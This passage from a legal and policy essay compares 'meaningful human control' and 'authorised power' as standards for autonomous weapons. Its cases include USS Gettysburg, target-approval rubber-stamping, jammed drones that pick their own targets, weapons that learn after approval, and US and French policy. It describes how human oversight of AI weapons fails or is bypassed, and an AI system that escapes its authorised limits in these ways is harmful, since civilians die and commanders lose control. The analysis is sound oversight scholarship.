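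Umbrello has a point about supervisors, but designers have the opposite problem, since they understand the machine but have never seen the road. A design team could have known that the profile fitted tractors, but not that a farmer would be driving one there that afternoon. Control in advance therefore depends on the link between those who know the machine and those who know the place. Boardman and McNeish accept that such control puts a greater burden on the earlier stages and makes accountability harder to locate in a complex network of people.

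They also describe a failure that government experts have begun to call "nominal human control", in which an army keeps a person in the system mainly to satisfy a policy, without giving them the time, understanding or ability to affect what happens. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

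### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Crootof recounts that at the 2015 talks in Geneva, several States doubted the value of meaningful human control as a concept and called it "too vague, subjective and unclear". Three States could agree to the same wording even if one thought it required a person's approval for each action, another thought a power of veto was enough, and a third thought writing the software was enough. Horowitz and Scharre worried that the phrase would become a platitude that only seemed to resolve the issue.

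Crootof agrees that "meaningful human control" is imprecise and doubts that listing its elements would fix this, because States would then argue about terms such as "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead. But Crootof thinks the imprecision may be a strength, because States often agree on a broad principle first, such as the right to life, and work out what it entails later. The law already prohibits weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" and weapons that cause "superfluous injury", though neither phrase is any clearer. Both prohibitions rule out extreme cases and leave less extreme ones to argument and State practice.

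Crootof's example of anti-personnel mines is less encouraging. Campaigners argued that the mines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate, and the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate. The general rule against indiscriminate weapons did not settle the dispute, so states that wanted to get rid of the mines negotiated a separate treaty in 1997 that banned them by name. Both sides in the debate over autonomous weapons might likewise cite a rule on meaningful human control without resolving their disagreement.

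Crootof does set one limit, which is that meaningful human control may add to the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions but should not weaken them. For example, a strict reading of control might favour a bomber with a pilot over a precision-guided munition, although the munition will often put fewer people at risk. Crootof would reject any definition that led to that result.

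Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the concept less vague by combining existing accounts into a framework with five parts: awareness, weaponeering (roughly, matching the weapon to the target), context control, predictability and accountability. The parts support each other. For example, an operator who restricts where the weapon may go also makes its behaviour easier to predict. Commanders can use the framework as a guide, but someone still has to decide how predictable a weapon must be.

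### Does existing law already supply the control?

Another objection is that the requirement adds nothing. *Autonomous weapons and human control*, a July 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues that an autonomous weapon is a computer running instructions that people wrote. (The blog's contributors do not speak for the ICRC.) On this view, people still make the decisions, but they define the decision process in advance instead of deciding during the attack. The existing rules therefore apply as they do to any other weapon, and meaningful control means taking whatever measures, human or technical, will keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent. Only sometimes will this require a person to supervise.

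Readers of the post asked how programmers could control the behaviour of a weapon that learns, since they did not write that behaviour. The author replied that developers would have to constrain what the weapon could learn and verify the result before anyone used it, but conceded that some questions remained open, such as whether lawyers would need to review the weapon again each time it learned something significant. Another reader doubted whether a programmer's choice of software architecture could be matched to a finding that a particular object is a military objective.

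The second doubt seems more serious, since it applies to simple weapons too. The author is right that machines do not make decisions in the legal sense, and Article 36 agrees. They disagree about what the earlier human decision can cover. Article 36 argues that programming the legal judgement into the machine abandons the law's case-by-case approach, because the programmer has decided only about a class of objects, without anyone deciding about the particular object. It also denies that existing law is enough, since that law leaves open how large an attack may be and how much a commander must know about the area.

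Horowitz and Scharre found the same split among supporters of the phrase. Some regard meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps people comply with existing law. Others regard it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon could meet every current rule and still be unlawful. The blog post is a strong objection to the second view. Supporters of the first could accept most of the post and still want the requirement in writing, to prevent armies from reading the existing rules too loosely.

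### Is control possible at machine speed?

A month later, the same blog published the opposite concern. The ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* argues that the technology itself removes the room for human moral judgement in three ways.

People who work with fast machines tend to rely on quick, automatic reasoning, so they overlook ambiguity and do not look for evidence against the computer's answer. This happens even when a person reviews every decision, so adding an approval step may achieve little. An AI system can also take account only of what somebody has turned into data, and it handles chairs and cats better than friendship or enmity. Its calculations may be unintelligible even to its engineers. A comparable case is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes and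 investigators needed years to explain it. Speed is another problem, because ship defences such as Phalanx detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds, and later systems could leave no time for anyone to intervene.

Even if all this is true, the standard may still be right. If some weapons cannot meet it, that is a reason not to use them, and many supporters of meaningful human control would be content with that. The argument from speed also holds only if control means intervening during the attack. A commander can exercise control without quick reactions by limiting a ship's defences to incoming missiles on the open sea, deciding when to switch them on, and turning them off when an airliner approaches.

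The cognitive argument is harder to answer because it also applies to weapons that would pass. A tired operator who approves forty targets an hour meets the formal requirement of level three but may be little better than the person with the light bulb. The author suggests that training and experience might help in principle, but doubts that people can build a good enough mental model of an advanced AI system. The author still thinks the concept could be useful for legislation, as long as nobody confuses legal control with genuine moral agency.

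### The NATO study

NATO's Science and Technology Organization has made the most sustained recent attempt to turn meaningful human control into engineering. Its research group's report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The report covers military AI in general, including weapons.

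The group classifies control as real-time or prior, held by one person or distributed among several, and direct or indirect. The disputes over individual attacks and over design thus become choices within a single concept. In the group's view, people, machines and organisations produce control together and have to maintain it throughout a system's life. The group offers 17 possible methods for doing so, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations. Nordic Defence Sector reports that none of them is a universal solution.

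The report also presents a "holistic bow-tie model", which members of the group had already set out in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). It connects the individual operator and machine with organisations, societies and the wider environment, to show how methods at these levels interact. The model may help a ministry spot gaps, but it is less likely to help an investigator who wants to know whether a particular officer had control of a particular drone.

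The group's earlier work is more useful for that purpose. Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of control from the NATO research. The human should have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. The company commander had plenty of choice before launch but little afterwards, and had very little ability to predict what the system would do.

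The group counts control exercised beforehand, so its idea of control is close to a good authorisation. Boardman and McNeish include decisions in the chain of command that limit the time, place and behaviour of a system, which is much of what brigade's order did. The six dimensions also require that the people who set those limits understood what the machine would do within them, which the written order alone could not show.

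The group also drafted sample requirements that a defence ministry could put in a contract and check before accepting a weapon. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide what to do and do it. The square brackets are in the original, and each project has to replace the bracketed phrase with a measurable figure. For the brigade's drone, somebody would have to specify a number of seconds and then test whether real operators could recognise a tractor and stop the attack in that time.

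## How the two standards judge the same weapons

A test of whether operators can recognise a tractor in time gives a result in seconds, which can be better or worse. Whether brigade had given the company commander permission to use the drone on that road at that hour is a yes-or-no question.

Control is a fact about what people know and can influence. It comes in degrees, so a legal test based on control has to specify how much is enough. Authority is a legal status that a person either has or lacks at any given moment. Someone who has authority can exceed it, for instance by attacking after the order has expired, whereas a person can have too little control but cannot exceed it in this sense. Lawyers may disagree about where the limits of an order lie, but an attack is either within those limits or outside them.

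The two standards also require different evidence. To assess control, an investigator examines displays, test results and training records, and tries to establish what the crew knew at each moment. To assess authority, the investigator needs the orders, the rules on who may issue them, and a record of when events occurred.

Neither implies the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Enough control | Too little control |
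|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | A ship's missile defence fires under standing orders while the crew supervises | An officer approves machine-selected targets in seconds |
| **No authority** | A soldier fires without permission | A drone loses its radio link and attacks something nobody chose |

The weapons in these cases are real, and the dated incidents happened. The captain's standing orders, the approving officer, the soldier and the drone that hits a milk lorry are invented.

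### A ship's missile defence

Close-in weapons such as Phalanx detect, track and fire on short-range threats, including anti-ship missiles and aircraft. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, these weapons exist to respond faster than people can.

A speaker quoted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* explained how people keep control of a similar system, C-RAM, which defends military bases on land against rockets and shells. The commander decides when to activate it, watches it and can stop it at any time. Its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where it may fire. When asked whether people really had time to intervene, the speaker replied that the system operated only for limited periods. That does not quite answer the question, but it suggests that most of the control lies in the decision to switch the system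 on.

Suppose a captain's standing orders allow the ship's gun to run on automatic when an attack is likely and no friendly or civilian aircraft are within ten kilometres. The captain checks the sky and switches it on, and two minutes later the gun destroys an incoming missile while the crew watches. Both standards accept this use. It meets the authorised power standard because the orders cover incoming missiles and let the captain activate the gun, and it meets the meaningful human control standard because the captain knew what else was in the air. A lawyer who follows Article 36 might object if the captain left the gun on for six hours, since nobody would have made a judgement about the later attacks.

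The loss of an American fighter jet in December 2024 shows how a commander can lose control and still have authority. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which ran air defence for a carrier group in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at US Navy jets coming in to land on the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind a second jet. The attack was not autonomous, because the captain chose to fire. But the captain relied on a picture of the sky that machines had assembled, as the supervisor of an automatic gun would.

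That picture was wrong. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two returning jets were labelled "unknown". The system that identifies friendly aircraft was also faulty, and according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know this. The battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although a voice on the radio had said "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), also blames a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means nobody challenged the captain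 strongly enough.

Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". Meaningful human control was therefore missing, even though a human made the decision and a full crew was on duty.

Whether the captain had authority to fire is less clear. The captain was surely authorised to shoot down missiles aimed at the carrier, but the target was a jet that the captain mistook for a missile. The shot exceeded that permission if it depended on what the target really was, but not if an honest belief was enough. Many lawyers would take a middle position and require the belief to be reasonable. In that case the investigators' finding counts against the captain, and authority depends on what the captain knew or should have known, which is a question about control.

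Such mistakes are not rare. The Associated Press's *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 on 4 December. The identification fault on the Gettysburg also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in the combat system they share.

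### An officer who approves targets in seconds

Target-recommendation software sorts through intelligence such as images and intercepted calls and proposes people or places to attack. A person approves or rejects each proposal, and a separate weapon carries out the strike. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon therefore excludes the software, but if the approval is only a formality, the machine has in effect selected the target.

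In the war against Iran in 2026, American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day, according to Rickli in Gulf News. At that rate, one person working round the clock would have had 86 seconds for each. Many people presumably shared the work, so the figure alone does not show that anyone hurried, but the pace explains why Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what kind of supervision would stop operators from "simply providing a rubber stamp".

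In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each man a system called Lavender picked out in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that such systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. In November 2026, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* described the AI-assisted weapons used in Gaza and Ukraine as still under remote human control. That may be true of the weapons, but it doesn't show how carefully people chose the targets.

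Suppose an officer has written authority to approve strikes on enemy fighters in one district for one night. The software proposes 200 addresses, and the officer approves each in about ten seconds without opening the files. One address is a flat that a fighter left months ago and where a family now lives.

The strikes fail the standard of meaningful human control because the officer did not examine the targets, and could not have done so at that rate. Authorised power supports a much weaker objection. A competent person gave the permission, the officer used it on the night and in the district it covered, and the log records who is answerable. The family was never a permitted target, so the strike on them exceeded the order. But if the other 199 strikes all hit fighters, as they may have, authorised power would allow them even though the officer examined none of the targets.

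A defender of the officer could say that commanders always rely on other people's work. A colonel who trusts an experienced analyst does not repeat the analysis, and software with a known error rate may be more reliable than a tired analyst. That is fair if somebody has measured the software's error rate in that district that month and the officer knows it. However, a colonel can question an analyst about a doubtful address, and the analyst has a duty of their own to get it right.

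A lawyer could also argue that the officer never really used the authority. In 1970 an English court quashed a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig gravel, because he had left his decision to the agriculture minister, who objected to the digging. Courts rarely review military targeting this way, but by the same reasoning, an officer who has a power of judgement and does not use it has only recorded the machine's choice.

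Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, in Asia Times in September 2026, distinguish systems that influence human judgement from autonomous weapons, which do the targeting themselves. That distinction is less clear when an officer approves a system's targets without opening the files on them.

### A soldier who fires without permission

Some armies guard borders and bases with sentry guns. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes one model, the Sentry Tech, which sits on top of a pillbox and has computerised sensors with some autonomy. The ICRC (2016) understood that people still started each attack by remote control.

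Suppose a soldier watches a stretch of border through the camera of such a gun. A ceasefire is due at six that evening, and the standing order is not to fire without the lieutenant's permission. At five the soldier sees an armed enemy scout, watches for ten minutes, makes sure no civilians are near, and shoots the scout without calling the lieutenant.

The soldier had about as much control over the attack as anyone could have. The soldier knew the weapon, the target and the surroundings, acted deliberately and could have stopped at any time. The shot also broke no rule on whom soldiers may attack, because the scout was an enemy combatant who had not surrendered. But the soldier had no authority to shoot, because the lieutenant had not given permission, and the ceasefire may now collapse.

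A lawyer defending the soldier would probably look for evidence of self-defence, since armies usually let soldiers protect themselves without asking first. If the scout had been aiming at the soldier's post, the soldier would have had permission.

Another disagreement is about whose control counts. The ICRC calls rules of engagement "a primary way" in which armies exert operational control over weapons, and says armies want the commander to control the whole operation. On this view, the soldier controlled the gun but the lieutenant lost control of the soldier, so the case fails both standards. Control can be defined to include obedience to orders, but the term then covers two different faults, losing control of the weapon and disobeying orders. A lock that only the lieutenant could release would have prevented this shot, while better cameras and training would not.

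Unlike most accounts of meaningful human control, authorised power allows for the fact that someone other than the person at the trigger may have good reasons not to fire. This might matter more as autonomy spreads. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a possible way for one person to direct many systems at once. A disobedient soldier with a hundred drones could do far more damage than one who starts a skirmish with a rifle.

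### A drone that loses its link

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals, so drones often lose contact with their operators, but what happens next depends on the drone.

Many Ukrainian drones use what their operators call "target lock". A person chooses a target on the video feed and marks it for the guidance software. If the link then drops, the drone continues towards that target. UNIAN, summarising a Business Insider report, gives the example of the Hornet, a drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal and may lose its satellite connection in a steep dive. Losing the link then changes little under either standard, because a person has already chosen the target and, if the orders allow it, has authority to attack it. The remaining risk is that a child walks into the camera's view during the last few seconds.

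Other drones do more on their own. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the target area, where it searches for and identifies the target independently. The expert warns that an error on a long flight could make such a drone threaten civilians or friendly troops. Ukraine said that when it attacked Russian air bases from hidden lorries in June 2025, some drones lost their signal, used AI to follow a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. Somebody had authorised those attacks, including the route and the kind of target.

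A drone can carry out a strike without any authority. Suppose a commander permits it to attack one fuel lorry in a depot. Jamming cuts the link on the way, and the lorry has gone by the time the drone arrives. The manufacturer's default setting makes the drone fly on and look for the nearest match, and it destroys a milk lorry in a village four kilometres away.

The strike fails meaningful human control because nobody knew about the milk lorry or could have stopped the attack, and it fails authorised power because the commander's order covered only one vehicle in one place. Lawyers could reasonably disagree over the commander's knowledge of the default setting. If the commander knew about it and launched the drone into an area full of jammers, the launch looks like permission to search beyond the depot. If the commander did not know, an engineer in a factory effectively set the limits of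 the attack without any power to order one. A careful authorisation would therefore specify what the weapon must do when it loses contact, and for most weapons that should probably be to abort.

In the best-documented recent case, the drone apparently had no link to an operator at all. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones in the attack had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator. Investigators believe the drone was programmed to fly to the petrol station and then pick its own final target, such as propane tanks. It never reached such a target. According to The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона*, it failed to get round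 a building next to the station.

These findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Still, the evidence is fairly specific. It includes the missing antennas and the unencrypted code, which Ukrainian experts said listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

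Meaningful human control was clearly lacking over the last part of that flight. Judging the attack by authorised power also requires knowing what the petrol station was used for. Somebody chose the station, so the attack was not unauthorised in the way the milk lorry's destruction was. But if it was an ordinary civilian station, no Russian officer had the power to order an attack on it, even in a signed order. If it supplied the army, the officer's authority might be sound, and the objection would be that nobody judged the danger to the customers when the drone arrived.

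A drone can stray without having chosen a target. On 2 December 2026 a Russian attack on Kyiv killed 10 people and injured more than 50, according to UA.News' *Russian Geran-5 drones may disappear from radar by changing their flight altitude* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reported that jamming had forced the drones to select targets with on-board systems. Its source was Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, who told UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* (2026) that the strikes were virtually random.

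*РЕБ не змушує "шахеди" падати* (Beskrestnov, 2026) mostly describes how Shahed drones navigate. A jammed drone may circle in search of a signal, or take its last satellite position and use a compass, an altimeter and other sensors to head for somewhere like the city centre. Some now use a camera-based system that is still inaccurate, and others fly so low to avoid radar that they hit houses on the outskirts. A drone that gets lost and hits a block of flats has not selected a target, so it is closer to a badly aimed rocket than to an autonomous weapon. Some Russian designs, however, can find and select targets without an operator, as Kryzhanivska (2026) notes in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Judging the attack by authorised power does not require knowing which kind of drone it was, because nobody has the power to order an attack on a city centre as a whole.

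### A weapon that learns after its authorisation

*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) considers weapons that, unlike those discussed so far, change between the order and the strike. An automatic system follows if-then rules that programmers wrote, while a learning system extracts patterns from data and changes itself to perform better. With reinforcement learning, it can keep training by trial and error where it operates. This helps it cope with unfamiliar surroundings but makes its actions harder to predict or to explain afterwards.

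Suppose a brigade authorises a drone on 1 June for use against enemy armoured vehicles. The drone adjusts itself after every flight. Over the month, it learns that vehicles moving along the tree line at dusk have usually been military, so it gives more weight to time and place and less to a vehicle's outline. At dusk on 30 June, it attacks a tractor that it would have ignored on 1 June.

The permission arguably still stood. The order specified the targets but not how the drone should recognise them, and nobody had cancelled it. Soldiers learn from experience too, and no army renews a soldier's orders after every patrol. The tractor was outside the order, but it would also have been outside the order if a soldier had made the same mistake.

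The case against seems stronger. Brigade approved the weapon on the basis of tests, and the drone that flew on 30 June would no longer have produced the same results. Similarly, a regulator's approval of a medicine does not cover later changes to its formula. A soldier who learns a new habit also still has a sense of what the order was for and can tell the lieutenant about the habit, whereas the drone's new habit may go unnoticed until it kills someone.

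Whether somebody can approve what a weapon has learned depends on when it learns. Kryzhanivska reports that analysts think Russia's recent daytime drone attacks serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If engineers collect the data, retrain the software and load a new version, somebody can test that version and approve it again before the next attack. An order could name the approved version, so that any update would end the permission. If a drone changes in flight, nobody can test and approve the change before the drone acts on it.

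Another method is to restrict what the weapon may learn. A speaker in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* suggested that a system might be "authorized to 'learn'" in some functions and strictly limited in others, through its software or its hardware. Brigade could let the drone learn better routes but not new signs of an armoured vehicle. Leaving the route to the weapon still requires care. The same speaker imagined a ground robot that has a tightly defined target but complete freedom in how it gets there, and that drives through a village and harms civilians before it attacks anything.

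Hua prefers to judge the weapon by its results, starting from a test proposed by the lawyer Alan Schuller. Under this test, a learning weapon is acceptable if one can reasonably predict that it will comply with international humanitarian law, and it then needs no further human control during use. Hua adds that because many learning systems can optimise a goal, it may one day be possible to program weapons to minimise civilian harm. In Hua's view, the law would then require the best achievable predictability, not merely a reasonable level. Hua thinks it far from clear that the law demands any minimum of human control over such weapons, and warns that compulsory approval before each attack could reduce compliance.

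If a machine really killed fewer civilians without supervision, that would be a serious argument against requiring supervision. But it is easier to minimise civilian deaths than to decide how many are acceptable. Schwarz and Dorsey argue that proportionality remains a qualitative judgement even when armies put figures on it, and that useful data from armed conflict is scarce. A drone could learn to predict how many people would die if it destroyed a bridge, but its data could not establish how many deaths destroying the bridge would justify.

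Schuller's test also requires human knowledge, because somebody has to be able to predict what the weapon will do after it has changed. The ICRC doubts whether testing can show that a self-learning weapon is reliable. Without reliable tests, the brigade cannot tell whether the drone's behaviour on 30 June still falls within the permission given on 1 June. The permission should then lapse, or at least cover only tested behaviour, and somebody has to watch for departures from that behaviour.

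### Whether authority needs control

Authorised power cannot replace meaningful human control. The officer with 200 addresses had a valid permission for that night and district but examined nothing. A supporter of authorised power might answer that a better permission would have required the officer to read each file, but this requirement would help only by making human control part of the permission.

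Another option is to keep the two tests separate and require every strike to pass both. This would catch the officer, the soldier and the drone that hit the milk lorry. It would also be fairly easy to administer, with engineers checking control and lawyers checking authority. But the two groups might never share their findings. On the Gettysburg, nobody properly reported the failures of the identification system and the data link up the chain of command, so the ship kept its authority to fire as if the equipment worked. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, later admitted that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the carrier group.

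That is a reason to make control a condition of authority, so that a permission holds only while the person using it knows enough and can do enough. *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, by the organisation Article 36, takes a similar view of legal reviews of new weapons. It argues that reviewers would first need a shared understanding of the control they are supposed to require. Without one, a reviewer who approves a weapon does so when nobody has defined its acceptable use.

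Control comes in degrees and can fade without anyone noticing, but people need to know whether they have permission to fire. The Gettysburg's captain did not know how little the crew could see. If the captain's authority had ended when awareness fell below some threshold, nobody on board could have said when that was.

Armies could deal with much of this by writing the condition as facts that people can check. An order might suspend automatic fire unless the crew has tested the identification system within the past hour. It might cap the number of targets one officer can approve in a night, require a drone to abort when it loses its link, or end the permission when engineers change the software. Brigade's order similarly required observers to report the road clear. Human Rights Watch (2025) recounts that the chair of the Geneva talks has asked whether control has to be direct. If it does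 not, conditions like these might count as a form of control.

They would still be proxies, because an officer can leave each file open for five minutes without reading it, and a crew can test a transponder that fails ten minutes later.

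## Military policies that already rely on authorisation

Some governments already include forms of authorisation in their policies on autonomous weapons. The United States requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, France wants to ban those that operate outside a responsible chain of command, and Britain accepts limits set in advance as a form of human involvement. Researchers in Australia have proposed that armies aim for "meaningful human command" instead of meaningful human control. None of these policies or proposals uses the term "authorised power", but all rely to some degree on a person giving permission before a weapon is used.

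Permission can cover a type of weapon or a particular use of it. An official who approves a new drone for service has not approved a specific flight, such as one down a farm road at 14:00. The brigade commander who approves that flight may know little about how the drone was tested.

### The American directive

The most detailed of these policies is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, published an annotated copy of the revised text. Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control with Scharre, presented the revision to reporters for the Pentagon.

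The directive's central rule is that an autonomous weapon must be designed to let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, battlefields and even functions of the same weapon. The rule does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each target. The rule alone therefore gives little guidance, and under the directive senior officials decide whether a particular weapon complies.

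Three of them must agree before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. Before the weapon enters service, three must agree again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Among other things, they have to verify that:

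- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator before going on;
- the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon;
- before it enters service, testers have tried it under realistic conditions, and trained operators can readily understand its displays;
- somebody will watch for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

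Officials may approve the weapon only if people will be able to understand and limit it, so control is a condition of authority here. The requirement to stop or seek human input would also have ruled out the drone strike that destroyed the milk lorry. The drone could not contact anyone because of the jamming, so it should have aborted.

An approval does not cover a later version if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. This partly resolves the case of the drone that learned to attack vehicles along the tree line at dusk. By 30 June its algorithm had probably changed enough to need a new review, but it changed a little after every flight, and perhaps no single change was substantial. A separate rule requires appropriate testing of any changes made after the initial operational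 tests, which would catch small changes too if somebody noticed them.

Many weapons do not need the senior approvals. Supervised systems that defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming objects are exempt, which covers most uses of guns like Phalanx. "Semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are also exempt. The directive does not apply to mines. The brigade's drone would need approval because "enemy armoured vehicles" is a general class of target. Under the directive, only a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, counts as selected by an operator.

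The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons would cover the weapons used against the 200 addresses that the officer approved without opening the files, because the officer formally selected every target. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, senior officials might have to consider whether ten seconds per address allowed an appropriate level of judgement.

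The deputy secretary of defence may also waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need, although Congress now requires notice of any waiver. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early scientific and technical research. DefenseScoop (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, when the policy was more than six years old, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or perhaps the exemptions covered everything the services wanted. Either way, there was no record by then of how strict the reviewers would be.

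The rules for when a weapon exceeds its limits mostly apply to the weapon, which should stop or request human input. People also have duties. For instance, senior regional commanders must not let anyone use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption without approval. But the directive sets no penalty for a breach, so any punishment would have to come from ordinary military law. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, among others. That criticism is right if the directive is meant to close the responsibility gap, but it is a little unfair to an internal policy on developing and using weapons, which would not normally create offences.

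### Which version is in force

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, urged the department to sharpen its definitions in the coming version. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the January 2023 text is apparently still in force.

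The memorandum does indicate the update's aim, which is for the armed forces to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful objective. This definition is closer to authorised power than "appropriate levels of human judgment" is, because it starts from who holds the authority and requires a lawful purpose. However, the memorandum's passage on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and privacy, but not mistaken strikes.

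To protect the chain of command, the memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A supporter of authorised power could agree with part of the requirement, because a software company has no legal competence to decide whom an army attacks. Supporters of meaningful human control have less reason to care who imposed a restraint, because a manufacturer's lock adds to control if it makes the weapon more predictable and the commander knows about it.

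*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine includes a forecast that the military will move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the forecast is right, any authorisation for such an action will have to come before the AI starts it, and the person monitoring it will at most be able to veto it.

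In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave a small office a central role in autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office will try out a new way of buying them that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. It is unclear how the two senior approvals fit into that process. They could slow it considerably, which would make the waiver tempting.

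An approval is also less useful if nobody later checks that its conditions still hold. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, some of them weapons. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four reported requirements not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the division in charge of teaching those principles had filled three of its ten posts. These findings don't prove that anyone broke the directive, because the principles come from a looser memo and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the approval that the directive requires before fielding depends on a monitoring regime,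 which needs staff.

### The French line between full and partial autonomy

France's definition of an unacceptable weapon refers to the chain of command. In views submitted to the UN Secretary-General, France (2024) would prohibit "fully" autonomous lethal weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. A more detailed annex also carries the names of Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway.

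A fully autonomous weapon operates "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". According to the annex, such a weapon can set its own objectives, or can change its initial programme or mission framework without human validation. A partially autonomous weapon may still identify, classify and attack targets by itself, but only under certain conditions.

- **The military command has assessed the situation.** Somebody has to look at the circumstances before handing anything over. A permission that headquarters issued months earlier for any road in the country would not seem to be enough.
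- **The command acts under its own responsibility.** Giving a task to the weapon does not give away the responsibility for it.
- **The command assigns tasks.** It may leave the "computation and execution" of those tasks to the weapon. The choice of mission stays with people.
- **The weapon works within a specific framework of action.** France describes this framework as limited in time and space and by determined objectives. People must define and validate it, together with the rules of engagement.

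After launch, people must be able to monitor whether the weapon is reliable and usable, and they must approve any substantial change to the mission parameters.

France's position is the closest of the three governments' to authorised power. It has a grantor and a set of limits, and it leaves responsibility where it was. Brigade's order to the company commander would satisfy most of it, because the order named the target, the road, the hours and the purpose. Beyond a valid grant, France requires people to understand the weapon well enough, for their role, to predict and explain its behaviour, and the company commander could not have predicted the attack on the tractor.

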